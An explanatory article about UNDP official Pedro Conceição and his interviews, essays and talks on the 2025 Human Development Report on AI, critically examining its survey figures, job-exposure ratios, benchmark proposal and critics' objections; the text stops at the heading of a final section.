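# Pedro Conceição on AI: his interviews, essays and talks on the 2025 Human Development Report

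## Conceição, his office and the 2025 report

Pedro Conceição directs the Human Development Report Office, the unit of the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) that writes the Human Development Report. The report has come out roughly once a year since 1990 and compares how people live across nearly all the world's countries. Conceição was lead author of the 2025 edition, which is about artificial intelligence. After UNDP released it on 6 May 2025, he explained it for months in press interviews, conference talks, essays and podcasts. He argues that AI's effect on people's lives depends mostly on what people decide to do with it, and much less on how capable the technology becomes.

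### Career and standing

According to the biography on the World Economic Forum's *Pedro Conceição* page, he took a physics degree at the Instituto Superior Técnico in Lisbon, then an economics degree at the Technical University of Lisbon and a doctorate in public policy at the University of Texas at Austin. He then taught science, technology and innovation policy in Lisbon. In October 2001 he joined UNDP as deputy director of its Office of Development Studies, which he later headed, and co-edited books on public finance and global public goods. He became chief economist for Africa in December 2009 and director for strategic policy in October 2014, where he co-led the UN's part in the G20 finance meetings. He has run the Human Development Report Office since January 2019. A biography from the Emirati foundation MBRF credits him as lead author of five reports, from 2019 to 2025.

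Conceição had already discussed AI during his years in strategic policy. In a GovInsider interview, *How the UN uses AI in the Sustainable Development Goals*, he described software that checks national budgets and development plans against the UN's goals by comparing the texts. The job had taken his colleagues two to three weeks and now took a couple of hours. He also warned against treating technology as "the endgame", a point similar to the one he made to audiences in 2025.

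Conceição's remarks carry less official weight than his title might suggest. The copyright page of UNDP's *A matter of choice* (2025), the AI report, carries the usual notice that its findings, analysis and recommendations are not the official position of UNDP or of the states on its Executive Board. In the acknowledgements, Conceição thanks Achim Steiner, UNDP's Administrator at the time, for protecting the office's "editorial independence". So when Conceição explains the report, he speaks as an author whose research UNDP publishes but has not adopted as policy, and nobody can fairly quote him as stating the UN's line on AI. UNDP is still closer to the report than the notice implies, since Steiner makes much the same case in his foreword and UNDP's press office promoted the findings under the agency's name.

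Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, was on the report's advisory board. He and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology", meaning that it will spread and take effect gradually, as earlier general technologies did. Conceição cites Narayanan for this view in interviews. According to the acknowledgements, board members are not responsible for the report's findings, but Narayanan is still not a wholly independent source.

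### Human development and how the office measures it

Human development means expanding people's real freedoms to live lives they value. The Pakistani economist Mahbub ul Haq launched the reports to put that idea in front of governments that judged progress by national income. The Indian economist and philosopher Amartya Sen supplied much of the theory with his capabilities approach, which asks what people are actually able to do and be. Two people with the same income can differ greatly in what they are able to do if one cannot read or lives a day's travel from a clinic. In "Who gains from AI?", an episode of the podcast *In Pursuit of Development*, Conceição drew on the historian David Engerman to argue that the idea grew out of lived experience in South Asia rather than a detached academic exercise.

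The Human Development Index (HDI) boils part of this down to one number between 0 and 1. For each country the office takes life expectancy at birth, years of schooling (both what adults have had and what children can expect) and national income per person. It rescales each one between a fixed floor and a fixed ceiling. For life expectancy these are 20 and 85 years, so a country where people live to 72 scores (72 − 20) / (85 − 20), or 0.8, on health. Income enters as a logarithm, since an extra thousand dollars changes more in a poor country than in a rich one. The index is the geometric mean of the three scores:

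HDI = (health × education × income)^(1/3)

Because the index multiplies the scores, a good score cannot easily make up for a very bad one. A value of 0.800 or more puts a country in the "very high" group. The high group starts at 0.700 and the medium group at 0.550, and any value below that is low.

Conceição calls the HDI "a relatively narrow metric". It doesn't measure political freedom, inequality within a country, or agency, which is people's ability to set goals, make choices and act on them. Agency is the 2025 report's main concern. The index describes conditions as AI arrives, and would reflect AI's effects only late, through longer lives, more schooling or higher incomes.

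### A slowdown and a widening gap

The first headline finding is that progress has slowed. The office projected that the global HDI would reach a record in 2024, but with the smallest yearly rise since 1990, excluding the crisis period that began with the pandemic. The launch press release, UNDP's *Human Development progress slows to a 35-year low* (2025), dates that period to 2020–2021, while the report's chart also excludes 2022. The average yearly rise since 1990 was about four and a half times the rise projected for 2024.

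Steiner warned in the press release that the world might reach the "very high" threshold decades later than expected. The notes to UNDP's 2025 report explain the basis for his warning. On the trend before 2020, the global average would have crossed 0.800 by 2030, and on the 2021–2024 trend it would do so in 2033. The delay would reach about three decades only if the change from 2023 to 2024 repeated every year. A single year's change is weak support for such a long delay, especially since the 2024 figure was still a projection. Life expectancy is probably better evidence of a lasting change. The office estimates that it rose by about 0.13 years annually in 2023–2024, compared with 0.27 between 1990 and 2019.

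The second finding is that the gap between low and very high HDI countries, which had been closing for decades, has now widened for four years in a row. On the podcast, Conceição described this as a shift from convergence, which he regards as the essence of development, to divergence.

These findings are also why a development agency is writing about AI. Countries that escaped poverty in recent decades mostly did it by building factories and exporting what they made. Conceição and his team think that route is narrowing because outside finance is short, trade tensions limit exports, and automation has reduced the number of manufacturing jobs. If AI only automates more work, it will narrow the route further, but they hope it might open others.

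### The argument about AI

Conceição and his team ask which choices would make AI work for people, and decline to forecast what it will do. They reject technological determinism, the view that a technology's capabilities settle its effects on society whatever people decide, whether the predicted effects are utopian or frightening. A job is a bundle of tasks, and AI may do some of them in place of a person (automation) while helping the person do others better or do something new (augmentation). They argue that whether AI mostly automates or augments depends on how firms reorganize work, what governments tax and subsidize, and what developers set out to build. They most want to avoid what the economist Daron Acemoglu calls "so-so AI", which replaces workers at tasks they already do well and adds little productivity. As a historical precedent, they cite factories that swapped a steam engine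 for an electric motor, changed nothing else and gained nothing. The gains came decades later, once owners had put motors on individual machines and spread production across a single floor. The team also thinks that high-stakes decisions will still need a person who can answer for them, however good the models become, because AI cannot bear responsibility for what it does.

The recommendations come under three headings. "Building a complementarity economy" means shifting incentives toward AI that augments people's work, for instance by rebalancing taxes on capital and labor (the team is wary of a tax on robots as such), giving workers a say in how employers use AI, and supporting people who lose their jobs to it. "Driving innovation with intent" concerns developers' aims. The team wants new benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI models, to measure whether a model advances human development.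 "Investing in capabilities that count" covers schools and clinics, with lessons fitted to what a pupil already knows and tools that let overstretched health workers treat more people. The team gives general directions and leaves the detailed policies to each country.

On the podcast, Conceição described the AI report as the second in a trilogy. The 2021/22 report had traced a new kind of global uncertainty to political polarization, rapid technological change, and the strain on climate and biodiversity, and he gave each of these its own report. Polarization was the theme in 2023/24, and the planet is the theme for 2026. Steiner's foreword recalls the lesson of the polarization report, that many crises persist because people have failed to act, even though solutions exist. Coming to AI from that conclusion helps explain the report's tone, because it naturally leads to looking at institutions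 before machines.

### What the survey asked and found

Much of what Conceição says about public hopes for AI comes from a survey his office commissioned. It covered more than 21,000 people in 21 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, with 19 questions in 36 languages. The method note, UNDP's *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* (2025), names GeoPoll as the polling company and reports a sample of 1,000 to 1,034 people in each country. People answered online in Germany and the United States and by telephone elsewhere. The 21 countries hold 63 percent of the world's population and range in size from China and India to Fiji and Comoros.

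About 20 percent of respondents were already using AI, and many more expected to start within a year. In the survey, 51 percent expected AI to automate their job and 61 percent expected it to augment their job. The press release reports the second figure as six in ten expecting a positive effect on their employment, and adds that only 13 percent feared AI could lead to job losses. Expectations of every kind were higher in poorer countries. In the low and medium HDI group, 70 percent thought AI would make them more productive at work, compared with 54 percent in very high HDI countries. The shares who thought it would help them find new kinds of jobs were 64 and 52 percent, and the shares who thought it would replace or greatly change their current job were 57 and 40 percent.

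These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. The "automation" question asked whether AI would replace a person's job or significantly change it, two very different outcomes. The "augmentation" question asked about finding job roles that do not yet exist, so it did not measure whether people expected AI to help them with their present work. The office also counted half of the "neutral" answers as yes. If 40 percent of people say "likely" and 20 percent are neutral, the reported figure is 50 percent. The report states this rule for its comparison of country groups, and the global averages seem to follow it too.

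The 13 percent is probably the share of respondents who expected automation alone, rather than a measure of fear. Nearly four in ten respondents expected both automation and augmentation, and subtracting them from the 51 percent who expected automation leaves about 13 percent. A chart in the report shows that this group made up between 11 and 15 percent of respondents in every occupation. If so, the 13 percent would exclude anyone who expected to lose a job to AI and then find a new kind of work, however frightened they were.

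The automation question is about "your current job", but according to UNDP's companion note on the respondents, just over two in five of them were in the workforce. The others were retired, studying, unemployed or keeping house. The four-in-ten figure is also a simple average of country results, so Comoros counts as much as China. These problems don't undermine the broad finding that people in poorer countries expect a lot from AI, both good and bad, but they are reasons not to make much of the ten-point lead of augmentation over automation.

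### His statements on AI and the report

His known statements from this period include the following, in order where the date is known.

- **11 February 2025, Paris.** A panel on a planned declaration on responsible AI, three months before the launch. The programme, ENS's *Towards the Hamburg Declaration on Responsible AI for the SDGs* (2025), lists him as a speaker, and a photograph in BMZ's *AI Action Summit in Paris*, from the German development ministry, shows him there.
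- **6 May 2025, launch.** A video recording, on the page for UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025* (2025), and a quotation in the press release. He also briefed the press.
- **26–28 May 2025, Berlin.** A talk with the Kenyan researcher Rose Mutiso at re:publica, a conference on digital society whose dates come from ECDF's *re:publica 2025* (2025). A summary and a video survive under the title of Conceição and Mutiso's *A matter of choice*.
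- **22 July 2025.** An essay for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank: Conceição's *Are we ready to meet the expectations of AI for development?* (2025). Full text.
- **October 2025.** The podcast with Dan Banik, *In Pursuit of Development*. Transcript.
- **Undated, for the report's release.** An interview with Diego Salama of the United Nations University, UNU's *Human Development in the Age of AI*. An article with quotations.
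- **Undated, after the global survey.** A press release on a survey in the Dominican Republic, UNDP's *AI and jobs*. One quotation, on the world's "great responsibility" to meet people's hopes for AI.

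## The launch and the first talks, May and June 2025

UNDP launched the report in Brussels on the morning of 6 May. According to the programme in Movendi's *Global Launch of the Human Development Report 2025* (2025), Conceição was to present the findings after opening remarks from Achim Steiner, from Belgium's foreign minister and, by video, from Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president. At least three of the five members of a later panel, "Choices", had helped with the report, so hard questions were unlikely. The economist Michael Spence co-chaired the report's advisory board, Rapelang Rabana sat on it, and Conceição thanks Rose Mutiso among the people who gave data, text or comments on the drafts.

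### What he told journalists

Conceição and Steiner also held a virtual press briefing. The best account is an article by Laboreo Longás (2025) for the Spanish newspaper *El País*, and a Brazilian institute republished it in Portuguese. English readers therefore get Conceição's remarks in translation, so their meaning is more reliable than their exact wording.

Conceição told the journalists that AI is neither a panacea nor a magic formula for social and economic problems. Steiner made the same point at greater length, warning that faith in AI alone makes people complacent about the political and social barriers that have long held countries back. Steiner also gave examples of AI in use, citing InkubaLM, a small language model for African languages, and a mobile device that health workers in remote Bhutanese villages use to spot risky pregnancies weeks before the birth, early enough to reach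 a hospital. Conceição kept to two general claims, one about science and one about inequality.

The first was that AI can speed up scientific discovery, which matters more now because there is evidence that the same amount of research effort yields less than it used to. Laboreo Longás gives the example of proteins. Working out a protein's structure used to take years of experiments, but AI can now predict it accurately, and open access to the predictions has helped people looking for new drugs. The report's chart shows a related measure, how disruptive new science and inventions are. In the chart's subtitle, the team claims a steady decline only up to 2010.

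Conceição was also more relaxed about automation at the briefing than in the report's overview, where he and his team want AI to speed up science by augmenting creative work and "not by automating" it. At the briefing he said that people could use AI both to automate parts of the scientific process and to complement it. That view fits the protein example better, because the software automated a task that scientists used to do by hand, and the gain came from what they could do next.

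His second claim was that the biggest divide of the future will be between people who can take advantage of AI and people who cannot, rather than between people and AI, and he gave this as a reason to teach people the skills they need. The overview instead describes a divide between societies that will use AI to complement what people do and societies that will use it to compete with them or mistake it for a faster version of older software. The two versions lead to different remedies. Training is most of the answer to a divide between individuals, but a country could train everyone and still be one of the societies where AI competes with people, because its employers used it mainly to cut staff.

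Either way, the gap between countries is wide. According to the full UNDP report, fewer than one in twenty students in low HDI countries have the basic skills to engage critically with new technologies. There are also gaps within countries. Michelle Muschett, UNDP's director for Latin America and the Caribbean, said that the richest fifth of people in her region have more than twice the access to AI of the poorest fifth.

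### Where the optimism came from

Other outlets were more optimistic about AI. Davies's Euronews article *Human development has slowed but AI could save us all* reported that AI "could save the day", a phrase that appears nowhere in UNDP's press release. It also said the survey had found that AI could narrow the equality gap, but a survey of people's expectations can't show that. UN News, the UN's own news service, was nearly as optimistic. Its article *‘Alarming’ slowdown in human development* called the report "strikingly upbeat" about AI's potential and put the section on jobs under the heading "Maybe the robots aren't coming for our jobs after all". Further down, it added that AI's impact is hard to predict and that the report's authors want to avoid "development disappointment".

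Most of this comes from the press release. In it, Steiner says that AI "is no panacea" and that "the choices we make" could reignite human development. The press office shortened this in the opening paragraph to say that AI itself could reignite development, leaving out the choices. It also put the survey's most hopeful figure, the six in ten who expected new job opportunities, directly under the headline. A headline writer could easily get from there to "AI could save us all".

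Conceição had some part in it too. In UNDP's release, he says that with the right policies AI can be a "crucial bridge" to knowledge and skills for "everyone from farmers to small business owners". Davies and UN News both used this quotation but not his warning about panaceas. It comes almost word for word from the report's overview, where the next paragraph opens with the point that all this depends on access to electricity. The release makes a similar point just before his quotation, but the quotation itself leaves it out.

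He also slightly overstated the survey's findings. In IPS's *Using AI as an Ally* (2025), a 22 May article about Latin America and the Caribbean, he said that up to two-thirds of people outside the richest countries expected AI to become an important part of their lives within a year. The survey question was how likely respondents were to use an AI tool for study, medical advice or work, so someone who expected to ask a chatbot a single medical question would count toward the two-thirds.

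The harshest reading came from the World Socialist Web Site (WSWS, 2025), which dismissed the hopes about jobs as "wishful thinking" for which the report offered no evidence. That is a fair comment on the survey, since people's expectations are poor evidence of what will happen, but it is too harsh on the report as a whole. The report cites studies in which AI improved the performance of newly hired call-centre workers, and others in which firms that used AI to develop products saw higher sales and employment. But these findings are about firms that had already adopted AI. They can't settle whether new kinds of work will appear in places where many people have no reliable power supply, which was the hope behind the cheerful coverage.

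### Choice, access and power

Conceição told IPS that AI matters less than the choices people make about it. He made the point more strongly to Diego Salama, head of partnerships and communications at UNU-MERIT, a United Nations University institute that studies innovation. "We must not cede agency to governments or tech leaders," he said, according to the university's summary.

The part about technology leaders follows easily from the rest of his argument. The part about governments is stranger, because he is a UN official whose recommendations include tax reform, social protection and job programmes, which only governments can deliver. He probably meant that the public shouldn't let ministers settle these questions alone, not that ministers should stay out of them. But he didn't tell Salama how an ordinary person would exercise the choice. He and his team acknowledge this problem in the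 report's overview, where they write that the choices that reach most people are whether to buy the latest gadget, accept the cookies, and sign terms of service they can't negotiate.

Conceição also told Salama that inequalities in access to AI are shrinking while inequalities of power remain. The report has evidence for both claims, but stronger evidence for the second. On access, the team found that by mid-2023 most web traffic to ChatGPT came from middle-income countries. But those countries hold about three-quarters of the world's people, so they could send most of the traffic and still use ChatGPT less per person than rich countries. The figure also shows little about the poorest countries, which are in a different income group.

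Organizations in the United States have built most of today's large AI models, followed by those in China and the United Kingdom. According to UN News, the United States also drew the largest share of global AI investment in 2024, $70.2 billion, and hosts about half of the world's data centers. UNU's summary places power over AI in the "Global North", which is only roughly right because China ranks second in both models and investment. A small number of countries and companies hold most of that power, and being fairly rich has not been enough for a country to join them.

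His answer to concentrated power was international cooperation, and he named the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy that UN member states adopted in 2024. The overview is more specific about where cooperation would help most, and its examples include testing AI models and content provenance, the ability to trace where a picture or text came from. Both are sensible candidates, because a country without the expertise to test a model could rely on another country's results. But shared testing would mainly help countries judge what the leading companies sell them, and would do much less to give them a say in what those companies build.

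At the end of May, Conceição took the same themes to re:publica in Berlin, where he appeared with Mutiso, who by then ran the African Tech Futures Lab. Their appearance was announced under the title of UNDP's report, as an attack on technological determinism and a discussion of how AI could serve development in Africa. The announcement also describes AI as something that "is and will be a game changer", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that nothing about AI's effects is settled in advance. The listed topics included new AI benchmarks, a proposal that he and his office were keen to promote that spring.

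### The proposal for new benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of marking the answers. Developers publish their new models' scores, and they work to raise them because high scores attract customers and investors. Whoever writes a popular benchmark therefore has some influence over what gets built, and Conceição and his team want to use that influence. In UNDP's overview, they acknowledge that present benchmarks are useful for judging a model's performance, capabilities and safety, and they propose adding to them.

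They complain that benchmarks treat people as a score to beat. They cite Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, as an example of the "apocalyptic" names that such tests get. This criticism seems to fit the publicity around benchmarks better than the benchmarks themselves. A high score on a hard exam is evidence that the model can answer hard questions, but it doesn't imply that the model should have someone's job.

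The fullest description of what the new benchmarks would measure is in a proposal that Conceição's office sent to the Internet Governance Forum, or IGF, an annual UN meeting on internet policy. The benchmarks would cover AI's effect on well-being, opportunity and agency, and a coalition of governments, companies, researchers and others would design and promote them. For example, two models that answer school mathematics questions equally well would get the same score on an ordinary benchmark. The new benchmarks would have to measure how well pupils do mathematics on their own after using each model.

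The main difficulty with such a benchmark comes from Conceição's own argument that AI's effects depend on how people use it. If he is right, a model has no single effect on human development to measure. The same tutoring software might help in a school where teachers plan lessons around it and do harm in one where pupils copy out its answers. The coalition would have to score a particular use in a particular place, probably by comparing pupils who had the software with similar pupils who didn't. Such trials are expensive and take months, and the developer might well have replaced the model by the time the results arrived.

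Some things are easier to measure in the model itself, and the report already contains something close to a benchmark for this, though the team doesn't present it as one. It cites researchers who compared ChatGPT's answers with those that people in 65 countries gave to the World Values Survey, a long-running study of beliefs and attitudes. ChatGPT's answers were closest to those of people in very high HDI countries and furthest from those of people in low HDI countries. Anyone could easily repeat the comparison for each new model. But it measures only how similar the answers are, and it isn't obvious that a model serves people better by agreeing with the average opinion in their country.

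The proposal leaves nearly all of this open. Conceição's office had not said which outcomes would count, how to weigh a gain in income against a loss of agency, who would do the scoring, who would pay, or why a company would publish a poor result. The founders of the HDI also wanted to reduce the influence of a dominant number, but they offered a formula specific enough for critics to argue with, which the benchmark proposal does not yet do.

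Conceição did not get to make the case at the forum in either of the sessions his office had proposed. The office had asked the IGF for a one-hour event or, as an alternative, a 30-minute version of the same talk. The organizers were still evaluating proposals ahead of a meeting in mid-April, so the office had chosen benchmarks as a main message before the report was published. Neither session is on the IGF's final lists of launches and lightning talks.

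No coalition or benchmark appears to have followed. The closest thing in the launch coverage is an "atlas of AI focused on human development", which Muschett told IPS that UNDP was preparing. She described it as a tool to help policymakers make good choices, so it would not change developers' own tests.

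## The essays on jobs and poorer countries, 2025

In the early summer Conceição wrote two short essays about countries that are running out of ways to create jobs and whether AI could help them. The World Bank published his *Envisioning the human development opportunity of AI* (2025) on one of its blogs on 24 June, and Brookings published the other essay four weeks later. Both condense parts of the 2025 report and overlap a good deal. The World Bank post has more of the reasoning about AI, and the Brookings essay has the numbers about jobs.

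### From the farm straight into services

Both essays start from the report's claim that exporting factory goods is becoming less viable as a route out of poverty. Conceição adds that in many poorer countries, workers who leave farming now move straight into services instead of factory jobs. Productivity in services such as health care and education has lagged behind the rest of the economy, so this move probably raises incomes less than a factory job once did.

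AI could help by making service workers more productive, but Conceição points out in the Brookings essay that higher productivity doesn't guarantee more jobs. That depends on the price elasticity of demand, meaning how much more people buy when the price falls. Suppose AI lets a bookkeeper handle twice as many accounts, and the price halves. If local shops then buy three times as much bookkeeping, the town needs 50 percent more bookkeepers. If they buy only 50 percent more, a quarter of the bookkeepers have no work. Conceição says that demand would "perhaps" grow enough.

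Conceição's main reason for hope is that poorer countries have plenty of workers but little advanced expertise, which AI could supply. In the World Bank post, he explains that earlier software made this shortage matter more. Computers took over routine tasks, and since 2006 occupations heavy in nonroutine tasks have gained more employment than routine ones in most countries, rich or poor. Nonroutine work often requires advanced expertise, so the change raised the value of what poorer countries lacked. AI could make this worse, because it can also do some nonroutine tasks, but Conceição thinks it can pass on know-how as well as information. For example, a farmer can already look up a list of crop diseases online, but a chatbot might help her work out which one her crop has.

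Other development economists share this hope. In *AI's impact on jobs may be smaller in developing countries*, Demombynes, Langbein and Weber suggest using AI to make up for shortages of skilled people in medicine and education. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* also treats the shortage of expertise as a main reason for optimism about AI.

### Why AI need not mean mainly automation

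Conceição gives four reasons in the World Bank post. The first is the report's point that high-stakes decisions need a person who can answer for them, and he adds that people decide which decisions count as high-stakes. He concludes that the opportunities for augmentation are unbounded. This is a good argument for keeping someone in charge, but we can infer little from it about how many people will have jobs, because one doctor could sign off on work that used to take ten.

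His second reason is that AI can speed up discovery and creative work. He borrows a phrase from the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who called AI an invention of a method of invention. His third reason is access to expertise, for which he returns to the evidence on call-centre workers. AI helped the least experienced and less skilled workers but had no detectable benefit for the most experienced. He adds that researchers have found similar results in writing, software development and management consultancy.

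He doesn't say how large the gains were, but his argument depends more on who gained. If AI passes on what experienced staff know, beginners should gain the most, and they did. But applying this result to poor countries is harder than he allows, because the beginners already had an employer, a working connection and customers to serve. Their employer might also later let the AI answer customers by itself, and a study of how well it helps staff can't rule that out.

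Some evidence points the other way. In a report on how people use its Claude models, the AI company Anthropic found that the level of education reflected in users' prompts correlates closely with the level reflected in the answers. It infers that countries with more education may be better placed to benefit, whatever their rates of adoption. The two findings can both be right, because a company can build software that offers a beginner the right suggestion at the right moment, while someone alone with a chatbot has to know what to ask. If that explains the difference, poorer countries would need tools designed for particular jobs, and general access to a chatbot would help them less.

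The fourth reason is personalization. AI can tailor a lesson to a pupil or advice to a patient at low cost, and Conceição thinks that better services could increase demand for teachers and health workers. In public schools, however, the number of teachers also depends on the ministry's budget, and a minister could use the same software to justify larger classes.

Conceição offers these as reasons to consider a possibility, and they are sufficient for that. In the Brookings essay he is happy for AI to take over drudgery, or tasks that it does consistently better than people, but he warns against so-so AI. A self-checkout till is a familiar equivalent from before AI, since the shop saves a wage by having the customer do the scanning. Besides the lost jobs, he writes, so-so AI brings a country other problems, such as exploitative work labelling training data and heavy use of energy and materials.

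### The exposure figures

The strongest numbers in the Brookings essay are estimates of exposure, meaning whether AI could perform or assist a job's tasks. Conceição's office analyzed employment data from the International Labour Organization (ILO) using a method that the ILO's Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond published in 2023. About 10 percent of jobs are exposed to augmentation in every HDI group. Low HDI countries have 20 such jobs for each one exposed to automation, while very high HDI countries have three.

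Of every 10 million jobs, about 1 million are exposed to augmentation in both low and very high HDI countries. About 50,000 are exposed to automation in low HDI countries, compared with about 333,000 in very high HDI countries. These numbers are rough because they are calculated from rounded figures. Low HDI countries therefore have a better ratio of augmentation to automation entirely because AI could take over fewer of their jobs.

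That makes the ratio less encouraging than it looks. Jobs exposed to automation are rarer in poor countries largely because office jobs are rarer there, and office work is one of the kinds of work people hope to find when they leave farming. If a low HDI country developed until its mix of jobs looked like Germany's, its ratio would fall from 20 to 1 toward 3 to 1.

The bigger problem is a third category of jobs that could go either way, which Conceição calls "a big unknown". It is the largest group of exposed jobs at every HDI level, so in the example it must contain at least 1 million jobs in each country. The table shows how the ratios would change if it contained exactly 1 million.

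| What happens to the 1 million unknown jobs | Low HDI: augmentation to automation | Very high HDI: augmentation to automation |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the essay | 20 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| AI augments all of them | 40 to 1 | 6 to 1 |
| AI augments half and automates half | 2.7 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 |
| AI automates all of them | 0.95 to 1 | 0.75 to 1 |

With an even split, most of the poorer country's advantage disappears. Conceição openly acknowledges the category and calls it a major opportunity to shape the future of work, which fits his general view. But he can't use the 20 to 1 ratio as evidence of how things will turn out, because that depends mostly on jobs the ratio excludes.

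Newer estimates support the pattern but not the size of the gap. According to the World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), generative AI puts 4.5 percent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation, against 14.2 percent in high-income countries. TechCentral.ie (2026) cites the same report as finding that AI could raise efficiency in 16.2 percent of jobs in developing countries and 18.7 percent in rich ones, which is the closest match to augmentation. The ratio of augmentation to automation is therefore about 3.6 to 1 in developing countries and 1.3 to 1 in rich ones. These ratios don't refute the earlier ones, because the World Bank's developing group includes many countries well above the low HDI level and its categories may differ from the ILO's of 2023. But they suggest that 20 to 1 is a poor guide to developing countries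 in general.

The ILO and the World Bank also wrote a joint background paper for that report, covering 135 countries and about two-thirds of the world's employment. According to a summary by eTrade for all, a digital trade portal, people whose jobs AI might take over tend to have internet access already, even in poor countries. But poorer regions lack the infrastructure and skills to capture the gains, as Digital Watch's *Digital divide shapes AI job outcomes* reports. So AI can more easily reach the jobs at risk than the jobs it might improve. If, hypothetically, 80 percent of the 50,000 workers in the example were online but only 20 percent of the 1 million were, the ratio among people AI could reach would be 5 to 1. Demombynes and colleagues expect disruption to come more slowly in poor countries than in rich ones, but it could still arrive before the productivity gains.

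### Electricity, the internet and actual use

Conceição knows that all this depends on a connection. On the podcast In Pursuit of Development, he described electricity, the internet and AI as three revolutions. During his office's consultations, many people told him they felt they had missed the first two and didn't want to miss the third. He treats electricity and the internet as prerequisites because AI needs little new equipment on the user's side. Power lines and cables take years of investment, but once a village has both, its people can open a chatbot the same day. In the World Bank post, he adds that anyone still offline falls even further behind.

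This is right about using AI through a phone, but less true of his other ambition, mentioned in the same podcast, that poorer countries should produce AI as well as use it. Producing AI takes computing power, data and engineers, and a broadband connection provides none of them. The World Bank lists more gaps for governments to close, adding skills and the quality of institutions to power and connectivity.

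The infrastructure gaps also make it hard to believe that two-thirds of people outside the richest countries would be using AI within a year, as the survey's respondents expected. That year ended around the start of 2026, and UNDP does not appear to have repeated the question, so nobody knows whether the forecast was right. By the World Bank's count, middle-income countries produced half of early ChatGPT traffic, which suggests that people there can take up AI very quickly, but that was in 2023, before the survey. The survey was also done by telephone, so it left out anyone without a phone. Two-thirds was probably too high for low HDI countries, where the World Bank was still warning about basic gaps in August 2026.

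### How much AI can now do alone

When Conceição wrote the essays, augmentation looked like the natural outcome because AI models could help with a piece of work but seldom finish it. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues measured this in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), using 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. AI agents got the same brief and files, and human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least equal to the professional's. The best agent passed on 2.5 percent of projects. Failed submissions included corrupt files and an eight-second video where the client had asked for eight minutes.

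By mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put the best rate at 15.8 percent. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The company's *Claude Fable 5.2* page gives the model's rate as 41.3 percent, about twice that of any other model listed. In 13 months the best rate had risen from one project in 40 to about two in five.

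The index leaves out work that involves talking to clients or being part of a team, where Conceição would expect people to keep an advantage. A model can also pass a task without being a good employee. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met its standard for staff. So the index doesn't show that AI has replaced two in five freelancers, or that it soon will.

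It weakens the case for augmentation in two ways. First, Conceição lists trade in services among the things AI could expand, and remote freelance work is a service that a designer in Nairobi can sell directly to a client in London. That client can now often choose between paying her and paying for the AI. In its mid-2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety capped spending on the most expensive model at $150 per project, below the $200 median fee. Second, the client does have a choice, as Conceição says, but has little reason to consider Kenyan development when making it.

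In the Brookings essay, Conceição says that the net effect on jobs depends partly on what new tasks appear over time. After earlier waves of automation, people moved to tasks that the machines couldn't do. Mazeika and colleagues argue that an AI able to do all of today's remote work would probably have general skills, and so could do many of the new jobs too. AI is well short of that, at 41.3 percent, but the new-tasks argument gets weaker as the rate rises, and it was already weaker in November 2026 than when Conceição made it. His objection to so-so AI also covers fewer cases each year, because his own rule allows an employer to automate once a model does the work clearly better than a person.

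### Whose choice it is

Juan Grigera, who studies technological change and development at King's College London, published the most direct challenge to the report, "AI and Development: Free Choice or Laws of Motion?", in *Development and Change* in 2026. King's Global Affairs (2026) summarises his case in *The UN Says AI Is a Matter of Choice. Whose Choice, Exactly?*. Grigera credits the report with rejecting the idea that technology simply arrives and remakes society. He objects to its use of the word "we", because a worker dismissed by an algorithm or a citizen under automated surveillance has no part in the choice that the report attributes to everyone.

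Grigera also found that AI appears about ten times a page in the UNDP report and is the grammatical subject about twice a page, while the firms that build and finance it get passing mentions at most. Steiner's foreword is easy to criticize on this point, because he writes of AI "racing ahead" and surging forward a few lines before insisting that people are in charge. The count on its own is weak evidence, since a report on any subject will mention that subject often. The figures on ownership are stronger evidence, and some come from the report itself, which says that one company makes 92 percent of the chips used to train AI and three providers hold 67 percent of cloud computing. Grigera adds that fewer than 20 corporations have produced almost every notable model since 2014.

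Conceição had conceded part of this before Grigera wrote. He told UNU that AI is a social and political challenge as well as a technical one, and that inequalities of power remain even as access spreads. In the World Bank post, he accepts that companies may not deploy AI in a "pro-worker" way and that the pathways he describes "may not pan out". He says policy choices will decide the outcome, but doesn't say whose. A low-HDI government can change its own taxes and labour laws, but it has almost no influence over what a chip maker or model developer in another country does. Conceição's only answer to this is international cooperation.

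Grigera's point about augmentation is harder for Conceição to reconcile with his view. Some augmentation widens a worker's discretion, as when an architect tries out designs with generative software, but Grigera thinks that much of it narrows it. A council officer who used to write replies to residents may end up approving replies that the software wrote. The exposure figures don't distinguish the two cases, so an unknown share of the 1 million "augmented" jobs in the earlier example could involve a loss of discretion. That loss matters in Conceição's terms even if the officer keeps the job and the pay and most economic measures show no harm, because he wants AI to expand agency. On the podcast he gave the example of a village health worker in India who serves more people with better information, but whether that is an improvement for her depends on whether she can overrule the software.

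The report uses radiology to showcase augmentation, but the case is less certain than it seemed. Although demand for radiologists has held up despite AI that reads scans, Grigera attributes this to staff shortages and caps on training places. He also cites a study in which burnout was higher among radiologists who used AI, though that might only be because overworked departments buy AI first. His objection about poorer countries is more convincing. The report suggests that AI could bring cancer screening to them, but a clinic needs a scanner, someone to maintain it and staff who can take a usable image before AI can read its scans.

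Grigera worries most that hopeful talk of choice could steer public and development funds toward the same few companies that limit everyone else's options. The risk is real for a health ministry that signs a long contract for a foreign AI service. It is much smaller for the investments Conceição puts first, electricity and broadband, because a village can use them no matter who owns the AI models.

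## The October 2025 podcast and his answers on risk

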